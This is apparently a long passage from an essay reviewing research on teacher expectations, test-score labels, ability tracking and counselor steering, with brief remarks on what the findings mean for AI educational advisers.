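Rosenthal and Jacobson also divided the results by sex, ability class and type of IQ, and found some odd patterns. In the first two grades, the named girls gained 40 points more in reasoning IQ than the other girls, while the named boys gained 11 points fewer than the other boys. Anyone who splits 65 children in so many ways will find some large differences by luck. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported in a footnote that when Rosenthal and Judy Evans repeated the experiment in two middle-class Midwestern schools, the named children had no advantage in total IQ. In reasoning IQ, the pattern was reversed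 and the boys benefited.

The experiment also tested only positive forecasts. For ethical reasons, nobody told teachers that a child would do badly, so even if all the results are right, they are weak evidence about discouraging forecasts.

### Teachers who already know the pupil

Many researchers tried to repeat the result, but according to Jussim, only about a third of the attempts succeeded. Critics concluded that the effect wasn't real. Defenders of the effect replied that chance alone would have produced successes in only about 5 percent of attempts. A 1978 review of 345 studies, some of them in laboratories and workplaces, settled that expectations can affect people's results, but left open whether they affect IQ.

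Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, found a likely reason for the conflicting results. He combined 18 experiments in which researchers had tried to raise teachers' expectations of certain pupils. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is less than 2 points on a typical IQ scale. However, it depended strongly on how long the teachers had known their pupils before they heard the false information:

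| Earlier contact | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 week | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 weeks | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 weeks | 8 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.32 is about 5 IQ points. How long teachers had known their pupils accounted for more than half of the variation between experiments. Teachers who had taught a child for months seem to have trusted their own judgment over what they were told. In one experiment that began late in the school year, 61 percent of the teachers later said they had not expected the named children to improve.

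This also suggests a different explanation for the age pattern at Oak School. In the experiments where teachers had little earlier contact with their pupils, the effect was 0.31 in the first two grades and 0.04 in grades three to six, but rose again to 0.25 in grade seven. If young children were simply easier to influence, the effect should have stayed low. Raudenbush pointed out that the seventh-graders had just moved to junior high school, where the teachers knew nothing about them. In grades three to six, teachers had probably already heard about their new pupils.

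His results weaken the coaching objection but don't remove it. Among experiments with two weeks of contact or less, the average effect was 0.34 when the testers knew which children the researchers had named, and 0.21 when they didn't. But in the one experiment that varied the testers' knowledge, the effect was 0.85 with informed testers and 0.19 with uninformed ones, and the 0.19 could easily be chance. The finding about contact has a weakness too, because researchers who reached teachers early tended to work harder at persuading them. In one case the principal met each teacher individually to stress how important the (false) IQ results were.

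### How much of the link is accuracy

Teachers usually base their expectations mostly on pupils' past work, which is a good guide to future work, rather than on false information from psychologists. To study these ordinary expectations, researchers record them early in the year. They then compare pupils with similar past marks and backgrounds to see whether those whose teachers expected more score higher at the end of the year.

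Teachers' expectations and test labels change pupils' results a little. Jussim estimates that an expectation one standard deviation higher typically raises a pupil's score by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. He attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and later achievement to teachers predicting accurately, and the rest to their expectations changing the results. So if the pupils a teacher rates highly finish the year 12 points ahead of the others, they would have been about 8 or 9 points ahead anyway.

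For grades that teachers give themselves, accuracy explains only about half of the link. The other half includes kinder marking of favored pupils.

Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* and also concluded that teachers' expectations do affect pupils' results, but usually only slightly. Expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they influence pupils. It was still unclear, they wrote, whether expectations change pupils' intelligence and whether their effects do more harm than good overall.

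The split between accuracy and self-fulfillment could overstate either one. A teacher may have noticed something the records leave out, such as a pupil who has just begun to enjoy reading, and progress that was coming anyway will then be attributed to the teacher's expectation. It is harder to see when self-fulfillment has been counted as accuracy. If a first-grade teacher's low expectations slowed a boy's reading, a second-grade teacher who expects little of him is accurate, and the effect of the first teacher's expectations is counted as part of that accuracy.

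### Two teachers, one pupil

Economists have since looked for differences in expectations that have nothing to do with the pupil. Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2020), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, used a national US survey in which two teachers of the same tenth-grader each said how much education they expected the pupil to complete. If one expected a college degree and the other didn't, at least one was wrong. The researchers used a statistical model of such errors to separate the effect of teachers' optimism from what they knew about the pupil.

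"Teacher Expectations Matter" found that higher expectations made pupils more likely to finish college, with an elasticity of 0.12. A 10 percent rise in teachers' estimate of a pupil's chances therefore raises the actual chance by about 1.2 percent. If teachers raised their estimate from 50 to 55 percent, a pupil's actual chance of finishing would rise from 40 to about 40.5 percent, which is a small change for one pupil. The method relies on disagreements between two teachers about the same pupil. The main doubt about it is that a disagreement may reflect real knowledge, for example if only one of the teachers has heard that the pupil's father is ill.

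The study also suggests that accurate forecasts may do harm. Hill and Jones report that it found teachers were too optimistic about pupils of every group, but more so about white pupils than Black pupils. If optimism helps pupils, Black pupils got less of that help because their teachers judged them more accurately.

Hill and Jones followed pupils in North Carolina's public schools between 2007 and 2013. The state asked teachers to place each pupil at one of four levels of mastery, from insufficient to superior, after the end-of-year tests but before the scores came out. Some teachers regularly gave higher ratings than others. The researchers measured each teacher's optimism from their ratings of pupils in other years, then checked whether the same child scored better in years with a more optimistic teacher. The tests were multiple choice, so lenient marking could not have raised the scores.

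A rating one level higher raised the pupil's score by about 0.07 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. As a check, the researchers looked at the optimism of teachers the pupils would only have later, and it had no effect on the pupils' current scores. The design can't fully rule out that optimistic teachers share other habits that help pupils.

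### Labels on test scores

Test labels show what happens when the prediction reaches the pupil directly. Massachusetts sends pupils a report with their score on the state mathematics test and one of four labels: Warning (or Failing), Needs Improvement, Proficient, or Advanced. The label adds no information to the score beside it, so any difference it makes is a label effect, a change in outcome caused by the category rather than by ability.

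Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011), in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, measured this effect with a regression discontinuity at the cut-offs between labels. They studied low-income pupils in the state's 22 urban school districts and chose cut-offs where the state treated pupils on both sides alike and colleges never saw the labels. Some tenth-graders needed an Advanced score for a state scholarship, so the researchers left out pupils whose eligibility could depend on that score.

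Tenth-graders who scored just high enough to be labeled Advanced were 5.1 percentage points more likely to enroll in college than those who just missed the label (p=0.024). Fewer than 60 percent of pupils near that cut-off enrolled, so this is a large effect for a one-word label. Eighth-graders who scored just high enough to avoid the Warning label were 2.1 points more likely to enroll (p=0.056), and 38 percent of pupils near that cut-off enrolled. Being labeled Proficient rather than Needs Improvement made no difference in either grade, nor did being labeled Advanced in eighth grade.

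Almost all of the effect was on pupils who had said before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college. For these tenth-graders, the Advanced label raised enrollment from about 39 to 49 percent (p=0.010). The label did not affect those who already planned to go. This fits Raudenbush's finding about teachers that a forecast has more influence on someone who hasn't yet formed a firm view.

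Comparing pupils just above and just below a cut-off can't show directly whether the better label encouraged some or the worse one discouraged others. Papay and colleagues therefore looked at pupils' earlier labels, assuming that a label affects pupils only when it tells them something new. Among low-scoring eighth graders, the effect appeared in those who had previously scored above Warning, which suggests that a first Warning discouraged them. Among high scorers, it appeared in those who had not been labelled Advanced before, which suggests that the label encouraged them. Jussim concludes that high expectations help pupils more than low ones harm them, contrary to what many early researchers supposed.

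It is less clear how the labels worked. Parents and teachers may also have seen them and changed how they treated the pupil. The researchers think at least part of the effect came from pupils' own reactions to the labels. Whether pupils responded depended on whether they planned to attend college, which teachers were unlikely to know.

Only one of the five enrollment estimates for the whole group passes the usual test of statistical significance, so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution. The journal version, *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (2016), still reports lasting effects on college-going. Similar messages elsewhere have had mixed results. In Colorado, pupils who read on their report for the ACT, a college entrance exam, that they were ready for college in a subject were no more likely to attend college. In Oakland, California, a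 message on a practice exam report about pupils' potential for Advanced Placement courses raised participation in those courses by 49 percentage points among the pupils surveyed. The Oakland message named a particular course that pupils could take next, which may explain its much larger effect. If so, the Oakland result is the better guide to the possible effect of a specific recommendation.

### Whether the effects build up, and for whom

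A small yearly effect could do great harm if it accumulated. Suppose low expectations cost a pupil 0.07 standard deviations a year. If each loss were permanent, eight years of them would add up to 0.56, enough to take an average pupil down to about the 29th percentile. If three-quarters of the accumulated loss disappeared each year, the total would never reach 0.1, and the pupil would fall only to about the 46th percentile.

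Classroom evidence suggests that the effect of teachers' expectations on pupils' results fades over time. Jussim's book chapter *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?* covers four studies that followed the effect over time, including the Pygmalion experiment. All four found that it faded at least somewhat, and none found that it built up. Several teachers may expect too little of a pupil in the same year, but Jussim argues that the usual estimates of the effect, 0.1 to 0.2, already include their combined influence.

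Hill and Jones also found no gain that lasted into later years, except when a pupil had the same teacher two years in a row. In that case, the first year's expectation had an even larger effect on the second year's score. This may be because a new teacher usually forms a new opinion. Pupils would have less of this protection if every new teacher saw the same forecast in their file, or if they kept consulting one AI adviser that remembered its earlier judgment. None of these studies tested either case.

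Some pupils may also be affected much more than average. Jussim reports that some of the largest effects on record were among African American pupils, pupils from poorer families and pupils with a history of low achievement. Jussim and Harber write more tentatively that powerful effects "may selectively occur" among stigmatized groups. The Massachusetts study included only low-income urban pupils, so it can't show whether they are affected more than richer pupils.

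Researchers disagree more about whether teachers expect too little of these groups. Jussim finds that race and class make little or no difference to most expectations after accounting for past achievement. Hill and Jones review research that suggests otherwise. In one US survey, white teachers expected less of Black pupils than Black teachers did of the same pupils. Dutch teachers who read identical essays predicted a lower school track when the name suggested an ethnic minority.

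Effects on test scores fade within a year or so while effects on college-going last, probably because enrolling in college is a decision, and a pupil needs to be discouraged only when making it. A boy who doesn't apply at 17 because of a Warning at 14 loses the place even if he later regains his confidence. A school's decision can also outlast the belief behind it, since a pupil may stay in a lower class long after the teacher who recommended it has forgotten why.

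## What tracking does to the pupils it sorts

Tracking means sorting pupils by judged ability into different classes, courses or schools. It rests on a prediction about how much each pupil can learn, and the placement then limits what the pupil has a chance to learn. A boy whose class never covers trigonometry will probably get trigonometry questions wrong, even if his teacher thinks he is brilliant.

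Two American books make the case against tracking. In *Making Inequality* (1976), the sociologist James Rosenbaum studied a single high school and found that pupils could move down from the college track but hardly ever moved up into it. He compared the system to a tournament in which a player who loses one round is out. Jeannie Oakes, in *Keeping Track* (1985), compared classes in 25 secondary schools. Pupils in the lower tracks, who were more often poor, Black or Hispanic, got less demanding material and less teaching time.

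Neither book could show how the same pupils would have done in a higher track, because schools had mostly put them in the lower one for already being behind. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer write in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (2010) that many early studies of American tracking had this problem. They cite a 1999 study in which Julian Betts and Jamie Shkolnik compared similar pupils in high schools with and without tracking. The strongest pupils did better with tracking and some in the middle may have done worse, but the weakest did about equally well either way.

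### What changes after the placement

Germany shows how much can depend on one placement. At about age 10, children move to a low-, medium- or high-track school, and only the high track leads straight to university. Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice*, compared what ninth-graders met in each:

| Ninth grade | Low track | Medium track | High track |
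|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of lessons a week | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Hours of science and computing | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Hours of second and third foreign languages | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Hours of vocational subjects | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Functions in mathematics | Often none | Basic | Advanced, including exponential |
| Classmates' average mathematics score (standard deviations from the mean) | −0.91 | −0.22 | +0.84 |
| Classmates with fewer than 25 books at home | 40% | 23% | 5% |
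| Teachers' minimum length of study | 4 years | 4 years | 5 years |

In German lessons, low-track pupils practiced writing CVs and filling in forms while high-track pupils interpreted historical documents. Two children who were equally able at age 10 could therefore know very different things at age 15.

These differences also affect later placements, because courses build on one another. Suppose a 13-year-old girl misses the cut-off for the top mathematics set by two marks. Her class spends less time on algebra, so at 15 she isn't ready for the advanced course, and at 16 she takes an easier exam. The teacher who keeps her out of the advanced course may be right that she would struggle in it, even if the first placement was a mistake.

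If the top set's lessons had been too fast for her, she might also have learned less algebra there than in the lower set.

### England's exam tiers

Exam entry is the one step where a placement can limit a pupil's result regardless of what the pupil knows. In England, pupils take exams called GCSEs at about 16, graded from 9 at the top to 1. Some subjects have two versions of the exam, called tiers. In maths, a pupil sits either the foundation tier or the higher tier and can't mix the two, under the exam regulator Ofqual's *GCSE Subject Level Conditions and Requirements for Mathematics* (2017). The foundation tier awards grades 1 to 5, and the higher tier awards grades 4 to 9, with a narrow grade 3 for pupils who just miss a 4.

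The exam board AQA's November 2025 mathematics papers carried 240 marks in each tier. According to AQA's *Subject grade boundaries* (2026), a foundation pupil needed 186 marks for a grade 5 and could get no higher grade, even with all 240. On the harder higher-tier papers, 94 marks earned a 5 and 126 earned a 6. A pupil who got just over half the marks on the higher tier would therefore have received a better grade than one with a perfect foundation score. The cap applies in other subjects too. Cambridge OCR's *June 2026 GCSE Grade Boundaries* (2026) shows no grade above 5 for foundation-tier chemistry.

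A school that enters a pupil for the foundation tier is in effect predicting a grade of 5 or lower, and the prediction comes true because 5 is the highest grade the tier allows. If the school later checks its tier decisions against the results, it will find that none of its foundation pupils got a 7, even if a dozen of them could have. The school would learn more by looking for foundation pupils with nearly full marks, who might have earned more than a 5 on the higher-tier paper.

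The tier also affects what pupils learn. Ofqual's rules reserve some mathematics for the higher tier and give algebra about 30 percent of the marks there, compared with 20 percent in the foundation tier. A teacher with a foundation class has good reason to skip the reserved topics. If the teacher realizes a few months before the exam that one pupil is much better than expected, the pupil can switch tiers but will still have missed two years of material.

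Schools also have a reason to be cautious about the higher tier, because a pupil who does badly enough on it gets no grade. On AQA's November papers this happened below 47 marks. In a letter to head teachers, Ofqual (2020) recommended the foundation tier in combined science for pupils likely to get one of the two lowest standard grades on the higher tier. It noted that just under 4,500 pupils had gone ungraded on the higher tier in 2019. Nobody can count the foundation pupils who would have earned a grade above that tier's cap, because they never sat the higher paper. Schools may therefore worry more about wrongly entering pupils for the higher tier than for the foundation tier.

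Most foundation pupils would presumably have got a 5 or less on either tier, so the cap doesn't lower their grade. It matters for those near the boundary who need a higher grade later. Many schools require at least a 6 or 7 to start advanced mathematics at 16, which foundation pupils can't get without taking another exam.

The rules on tiering could change for younger pupils. On November 30, 2026, Ofqual (2026) opened a consultation on GCSEs that schools will teach from September 2029. Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026), which covers individual subjects, includes proposals on tiering.

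### Early tracking and inequality

England's tiers sort pupils within a school. Some countries send children to different schools from as early as age 10, while others keep them together until 16 or later. Hanushek and Wößmann (2005), in *Does Educational Tracking Affect Performance and Inequality?*, used these differences to study how early tracking affects a whole country's results.

The two economists measured how much each country's spread of test scores changed between fourth grade, before any country had started tracking, and age 15. Scores at 15 alone would not have isolated the effect of tracking, because countries differ in many other ways. For example, none of the five countries with the widest spread of reading scores in fourth grade went on to track early.

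In the most recent reading tests, which covered 18 countries, the spread of scores grew relative to the international average in every early-tracking country except Slovakia. It shrank in every country without early tracking except Sweden and Latvia. Germany had the largest increase. The estimated effect of early tracking was about a quarter of the gap between the countries with the widest and narrowest spreads at age 15.

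Hanushek and Wößmann repeated the comparison with other tests in reading, mathematics and science. Seven of the eight comparisons pointed towards more inequality, but only four were statistically significant, even at the lenient 10 percent level. Many of the same countries appear in all eight, so the comparisons are not independent.

The effect on average scores was less consistent. Early tracking was associated with clearly lower reading scores and slightly lower mathematics scores, but with higher science scores in one comparison. There was little sign that strong pupils gained at the expense of weak ones. In the 18-country reading comparison, both groups lost, and the weakest pupils lost about twice as much as the strongest.

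With so few countries, the results depend heavily on how researchers classify each one. According to Dustmann and colleagues, Fabian Waldinger found in 2007 that the conclusion was sensitive to which countries counted as tracked. The evidence that early tracking widens gaps is therefore only suggestive. It also can't show whether a particular German child would have learned more in a different school.

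### The trial in Kenya

The best evidence that tracking can help weak pupils comes from a randomized trial in western Kenya. In 2005, 121 primary schools with a single first-grade class received money for a second teacher and split the class in two. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 60 of the schools to divide the children by their earlier marks, while the other 61 divided them at random.

After 18 months, pupils in the tracking schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, or 0.18 after adjustment for their starting scores and other differences. With similar adjustment, the top half gained 0.19 and the bottom half 0.16. A year after the tracking ended, pupils from the tracking schools were still 0.16 ahead.

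The researchers explain the result with a model of what a pupil learns. Leaving out chance, the pupil's final score y is

y = x + f(x̄) + g(e) · h(x\* − x).

Here x is the pupil's starting score, and f(x̄) is the help from classmates with an average score of x̄. The teacher's effort is e, and the level of teaching is x\*. The term h is largest when that level matches the pupil's own and falls to zero when the two are too far apart.

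An invented example shows why a weak pupil can gain from losing strong classmates. Suppose pupils learn only from lessons within 30 points of their own level, and the teacher of a mixed class aims at 75. A pupil at 35 learns nothing from those lessons. If the school splits the class and the teacher of the lower half aims at 40, the pupil can follow the lessons. This may help the pupil much more than the stronger classmates did.

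Kenyan teachers had reason to aim their lessons at strong pupils. The main exam came at the end of eighth grade, after many weak pupils had dropped out, so any reward for good results depended mostly on the strong ones. In schools that tracked, pupils in the lower half gained most in basic skills and those in the upper half in more advanced ones, as the model predicts if teachers adjusted their lessons. But teachers in tracking schools also spent more time in class teaching, especially in the upper sections, so better-matched lessons may not explain the whole gain.

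Duflo and colleagues also compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off between the two sections. They found no detectable difference in final scores, although the pupils just above the cut-off had much stronger classmates.

The trial is good evidence about sorting young children for a short time. Both sections were in the same school and followed the national curriculum, and a place in the lower one didn't bar a child from any later exam, so the trial provides little evidence about a system where the lower group stops learning algebra.

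### Gifted classes in Florida

Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied how a large Florida school district chose children for its gifted program. State law required an IQ of at least 130, or 116 for children who were still learning English or whose families were poor enough to qualify for subsidized school lunches. But children usually took the IQ test only if a parent or teacher had suggested it. Black and Hispanic children made up 60 percent of the district's pupils but only 28 percent of its gifted third-graders.

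In 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a short test of reasoning without words. Children who did well could then take the full IQ test, and the IQ requirements stayed the same. Card and Giuliano compared the two year groups before the change with the two after it:

| Share of third-graders in the gifted program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Poor pupils and English learners | 1.4% | 4.3% |
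| Other pupils | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Black pupils | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Hispanic pupils | 2.1% | 5.7% |

Part of the rise may reflect a trend that had already begun. After allowing for such a trend, the estimated effect was 1.5 percentage points for all pupils and 2.5 for poor pupils and English learners. Similar schools elsewhere in Florida changed little over those years. The district suspended the screening in 2010 to save money, and by 2011 the gifted share had returned to its old level.

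Many of the newly chosen children had IQs well above the minimum. The old system had missed them because nobody had suggested they take the test. Nobody could have found the mistake in the district's records, because a child who never took the test looked the same there as one who would have failed it. Software trained on those records to predict who belonged in the program would probably have missed the same children.

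A companion study, *Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?* (Card and Giuliano, 2016), examined how a higher-track class affected the pupils in it. From 2004, any school in the district with at least one gifted fourth-grader had to open a separate class for gifted pupils. Most schools had too few gifted pupils to fill the class, so they gave the remaining seats to the pupils with the highest scores on the previous year's state tests. Card and Giuliano could therefore use a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a seat.

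Black and Hispanic pupils who got a seat in the separate class gained about 0.5 standard deviations in reading and mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 69th. The gains lasted until at least sixth grade. White pupils gained little or nothing. The researchers also compared year groups with and without a separate class and found no sign that the separate class harmed the pupils who stayed in ordinary classes.

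Pupils in the separate classes used the same textbooks and took the same state tests as everyone else, although their teachers could move faster. Differences in teachers and classmates explained only about a tenth of the gain. Card and Giuliano suspect that low expectations and pressure from other pupils had held back able minority pupils in ordinary classes. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why white pupils in the separate classes did not benefit.

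### Teachers' recommendations in Germany and the Netherlands

In Germany, elementary school teachers recommend a track for each child at the end of fourth grade. Dustmann and colleagues explain that parents have the final word in 10 of the 16 states. In the other six, the teacher's recommendation is close to a decision, because a child whose parents want a different track must have the required marks or pass a special test.

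Dustmann and colleagues used dates of birth to find out how the track affects similar children. Children born just after June 30 usually start school a year later than those born just before it, so they are older when teachers judge them and somewhat more likely to enter a higher track. Among West Germans born between 1961 and 1976, this difference in birth date changed the track of roughly 4 in 100 children. Whether a child is born in late June or early July is close to chance, so a lasting effect of the track should appear as a difference between the two groups as adults.

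After adjustment for work experience, men over 30 who were born in July earned within about 0.1 percent of what those born in June earned. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time in work and were equally likely to have white-collar jobs. So few children changed track that a higher track could have raised their wages by several percent without this being clear from the data. But the track is unlikely to have caused all of the usual pay gaps, which are 16 percent between the low and medium tracks and 23 percent between the medium and high tracks.

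The researchers think these children caught up by changing track later. Only about 2 percent of pupils switch during grades 5 to 9, but at 15 or 16 a pupil who finishes the medium track can move to an ordinary high-track school or to a specialized one, such as one for business or health. In more recent year groups from two states, children born in July were 5.2 percentage points more likely than those born in June to be in the high track at 14. They were only 2 points more likely to graduate from an ordinary high-track school, and the difference disappeared when the researchers included the specialized schools.

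Some of the catching up happened because children whose later birthdays had helped them into the high track were a little more likely to finish it without going on to complete a degree.

These findings apply to borderline pupils, for whom being a few months older could mean a different track. They don't show that a very able child would recover from five years in the low track. Hanushek and Wößmann cite research suggesting that family background influences German placements even among children with similar early achievement. Some of the children affected may be far from the borderline.

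Dutch evidence is less reassuring. *The long-run effects of secondary school track assignment* (2019) followed people up to the age of 42 who had been on the borderline between two of the Netherlands' four tracks. The effect of attending the higher track depended on which two they were:

| Borderline | Years of schooling | Later wages |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and second tracks | About 1.5 more | About 15% higher |
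| Second and third tracks | No change | About 12% lower |
| Third and highest tracks | About 1.5 more | About 3–7% higher |

If schools drew the lines between tracks in the right places, a pupil on the borderline should do about equally well on either side. The results suggest that too many pupils went into the lowest track, and that some in the middle would have earned more if they had aimed lower. An adviser that always recommended the more ambitious option would have helped some pupils in the lowest track but reduced the earnings of some in the middle.

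### Placements that can be undone

Germany had the largest increase in inequality between fourth grade and age 15, yet tracking had almost no lasting effect on borderline pupils there. These findings are compatible because the researchers measured outcomes at different ages. Hanushek and Wößmann used a test that pupils took at 15, after about five years in separate schools and just before the main chance to switch, while Dustmann and colleagues measured wages after age 30. The studies also concern different people, since a country's spread of scores depends on all its pupils, including those far from any borderline.

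The Kenyan and Florida results don't contradict Oakes's account of dull lessons in lower tracks. The Kenyan pupils in the lower sections kept the same curriculum and got lessons that suited them better. The Florida program moved a small group of high scorers into a separate class and left most of the other pupils where they were.

Together, the studies suggest that a wrong placement does lasting harm mainly when a pupil can't undo it. This is an inference, because none of the researchers randomly opened or closed a route between tracks. Hanushek and Wößmann listed the question as one for future research in 2005, and the German study is the most direct evidence on it here. A formal route between tracks may not be enough to prevent the harm. Dutch pupils can also finish one track and then join the next one up, yet the first placement still affected some of them decades later.

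German pupils were unusually well placed to switch tracks. The specialized schools are partly meant to take in medium-track graduates, and their certificates give access to university, though sometimes only in certain fields. Universities had to admit applicants mainly on marks, whichever type of high-track school they came from. An English pupil with a grade 5 in the foundation tier can also sit the higher tier later, but must first learn the topics that the foundation tier leaves out, perhaps while taking other courses that assume knowledge of them.

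For AI advice, this means that the difficulty of changing course later matters as much as the accuracy of the prediction. If a chatbot wrongly tells a 14-year-old that she would prefer biology club to coding club, she can switch in a month. But if it wrongly tells her to drop physics, she may be unable to take any engineering degree that requires it, and each term without physics makes it harder to return. Advice to drop physics is therefore a consequential recommendation, meaning that it can close off later options and is hard to reverse, even if the software gives both pieces of advice with equal confidence.

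An adviser can also make an old placement harder to undo by mistaking its effects for the pupil's ability. Ofqual's *GCSE tier entry in 2020* (2020) explains that GCSE certificates don't show which tier a pupil sat. A program that reads a 5 in mathematics can't tell a higher-tier pupil who barely got the grade from a foundation-tier pupil who got every question right, so unless it asks which tier they sat, it will probably give both the same advice.

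## How counselors steer pupils, and with what effect

Steering means changing a person's choice through advice, without removing the other options. If a counselor persuades a boy that he would be happier as an electrician than as an engineer, he can still apply to study engineering. He probably won't, and the school's files will then show electrical work as his own choice. Schools record decisions to put pupils in lower classes, but they usually have no record of conversations like this one.

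### Early studies of counseling

In 1960 the sociologist Burton Clark described how a junior college in California dealt with students who hoped to transfer to a four-year college but seemed unlikely to manage it. The college admitted almost anyone, so it could not reject them. It gave them an entrance test and put those with low scores in remedial classes. Counselors went over students' marks with them before each term, and an orientation course asked students to compare their plans with their abilities. Students whose marks stayed low received warning notices and then went on probation. Meanwhile the counselors suggested alternatives, such as training as an engineering aide instead of an engineer, which they avoided calling second best.

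Clark called this process "cooling out," a term from confidence tricksters, who sometimes leave an accomplice behind to calm the victim. Because it was gradual, students could come to see the new plan as their own idea. Clark thought it softened a disappointment many of them would have faced anyway, since American culture encouraged more people to pursue degrees than colleges could graduate. He had no comparison group, so he couldn't tell how many would have transferred if the counselors had encouraged them.

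Cicourel and Kitsuse (1963), in *The educational decision-makers*, looked at an earlier stage, when counselors at a large suburban high school decided which pupils were college material. The counselors used test scores and marks, but also their impressions of a pupil's manners, appearance and family. These impressions mattered most when scores and marks didn't match. A counselor could see a pupil with high scores and poor marks as a bright child who needed a push or as a troublemaker, and the pupil's social class could affect that judgment. The counselors also helped choose pupils' courses, so a wrong impression in ninth grade could leave a pupil without the courses colleges required.

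Frederick Erickson and Jeffrey Shultz filmed counseling interviews at junior colleges for *The Counselor as Gatekeeper* (1982), then showed the films to the counselors and students and asked for their comments. Counselors tended to be friendlier and more helpful when they found they had something in common with the student, such as a sport or a parish. This could matter more than whether the two had the same ethnic background. The films also showed some white counselors misreading how Black students listened. The counselors expected a nod or a murmur at certain points, and when a student listened without giving one, they explained the same thing again in simpler words. The student could feel talked down to, and the counselor came away thinking the student was slow.

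These studies are good evidence of how counselors can steer pupils, but weak evidence of how often steering changes a pupil's life, because no researcher could observe the same pupil with a different counselor.

### Identical transcripts with different names

In *Do School Counselors Exhibit Bias in Recommending Students for Advanced Coursework?*, Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt (2019) asked counselors to judge school transcripts that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or white girl or boy. The counselors were least likely to recommend Black girls for Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus, a college-level course for high school pupils, and rated them the least prepared.

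According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, counselors were 20 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black girl with a strong academic and behavioral record than an unnamed pupil with the same record. For a borderline record, the gap was 25 points. Counselors were also 11 points less likely to recommend a white boy with a borderline record than the unnamed pupil, which doesn't fit a simple story of bias in favor of white boys.

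The sample was small. The researchers recruited volunteers at an education conference and used the answers of the 152 who had worked as high school counselors. They called the study a pilot in their plan for a larger trial, which is in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance.

A later experiment by Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt (2024), *What's in a Name?*, found that white boys were more likely to get a recommendation for AP Calculus than other pupils who seemed equally prepared. Hiding the names did not improve any group's chances and could do harm. Both experiments suggest that counselors' recommendations depend partly on a pupil's race and sex, but their results differ on who gains and whether removing names helps.

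For a dissertation, Saunders ran a smaller experiment with 88 teachers and counselors and found no difference in what they expected of pupils of different races. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A survey reported by Diverse: Issues In Higher Education gives some support to Cicourel and Kitsuse's point about class. Counselors were more likely to recommend four-year colleges to pupils from richer families, whatever the pupils' marks, race or sex. But only 1,700 of the 20,000 counselors who received the survey answered, and some may have reasoned that poorer families couldn't afford the fees.

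None of these counselors was advising a real pupil, so the experiments can't show whether the pupil would have followed the advice.

### Counselors assigned by last name

About a third of public high schools in Massachusetts assign counselors by the first letters of pupils' last names. One counselor might take A to F and another G to M, so pupils called Foster and Garcia get different counselors for a reason that has almost nothing to do with either of them. Mulhern (2023), in *Beyond Teachers*, used this rule to measure how much individual counselors matter.

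Mulhern estimated each counselor's effectiveness in a given year from the results of pupils in other years, then checked whether the estimate predicted that year's results. The main estimates in her *Online Appendix for “Beyond Teachers”* (2023) compare an average counselor with one who is a standard deviation better, or more effective than about 84 percent of counselors. Pupils with the better counselor were 2.1 percentage points more likely to finish high school, 2.2 points more likely to attend college and 1.8 points more likely to stay there after the first year. For a counselor with 250 pupils, that is about five more high school graduates.

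The appendix also contains a good check on the method. For each additional point in a counselor's estimated effect on graduation, the graduation rate of pupils with last names in that counselor's range was about 0.8 points higher. Pupils at the same school whose names fell up to six letters outside the range showed no clear difference. This pattern is hard to explain unless the counselors caused it.

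Pupils who were already behind gained the most. In *Better School Counselors, Better Outcomes* (Education Next, 2020), which used an earlier version of the estimates, Mulhern reported that a better counselor raised the graduation rate of low-achieving pupils by 3.4 percentage points. The schools in her sample were whiter and richer than the state as a whole, but the effects were slightly larger when she reweighted the results to match the state's pupils.

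Mulhern found that better counselors affected whether pupils took the SAT (a college entrance exam) and which colleges they attended. She found little difference in tenth-grade test scores or course grades, so better counselors did not seem to teach pupils more. She concluded that counselors mainly help by giving information and practical assistance.

Her clearest evidence of steering is that pupils were more likely to attend colleges like their counselors' own. Pupils whose counselor had attended an elite college were about 2 percentage points more likely to attend one themselves. Counselors who had attended public or large colleges also shifted pupils towards colleges of the same kind. Pupils were assigned to counselors alphabetically, so their own interests can't explain this. Counselors from selective colleges seem to have changed where pupils went, even though they were no more effective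 overall.

Non-white pupils were 3.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, and to attend college, if their counselor was also non-white. Mulhern suggests that these counselors may understand the pupils better or expect more of them, or that the pupils may trust them more. The last explanation fits what Erickson and Shultz saw on film, but Mulhern's data can't be used to distinguish between the three.

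### Immigrant pupils in Italy

In Italy, pupils choose between vocational, technical and academic high schools at the end of eighth grade. Their teachers recommend a type of school, but the family can ignore the recommendation. About 70 percent of Italians who finish a technical or academic school go on to higher education, compared with 20 percent of those who finish a vocational one, though part of this gap reflects differences between the pupils.

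Immigrant boys chose vocational schools more often than Italian boys with the same test scores. In *Goals and Gaps*, Carlana, La Ferrara and Pinotti (2022) tested a program meant to change this. They randomly chose 70 of 145 middle schools in five northern Italian cities to offer it. In all 145 schools, they followed the ten immigrant pupils with the highest sixth-grade scores. After some left or repeated a year, 1,217 pupils remained.

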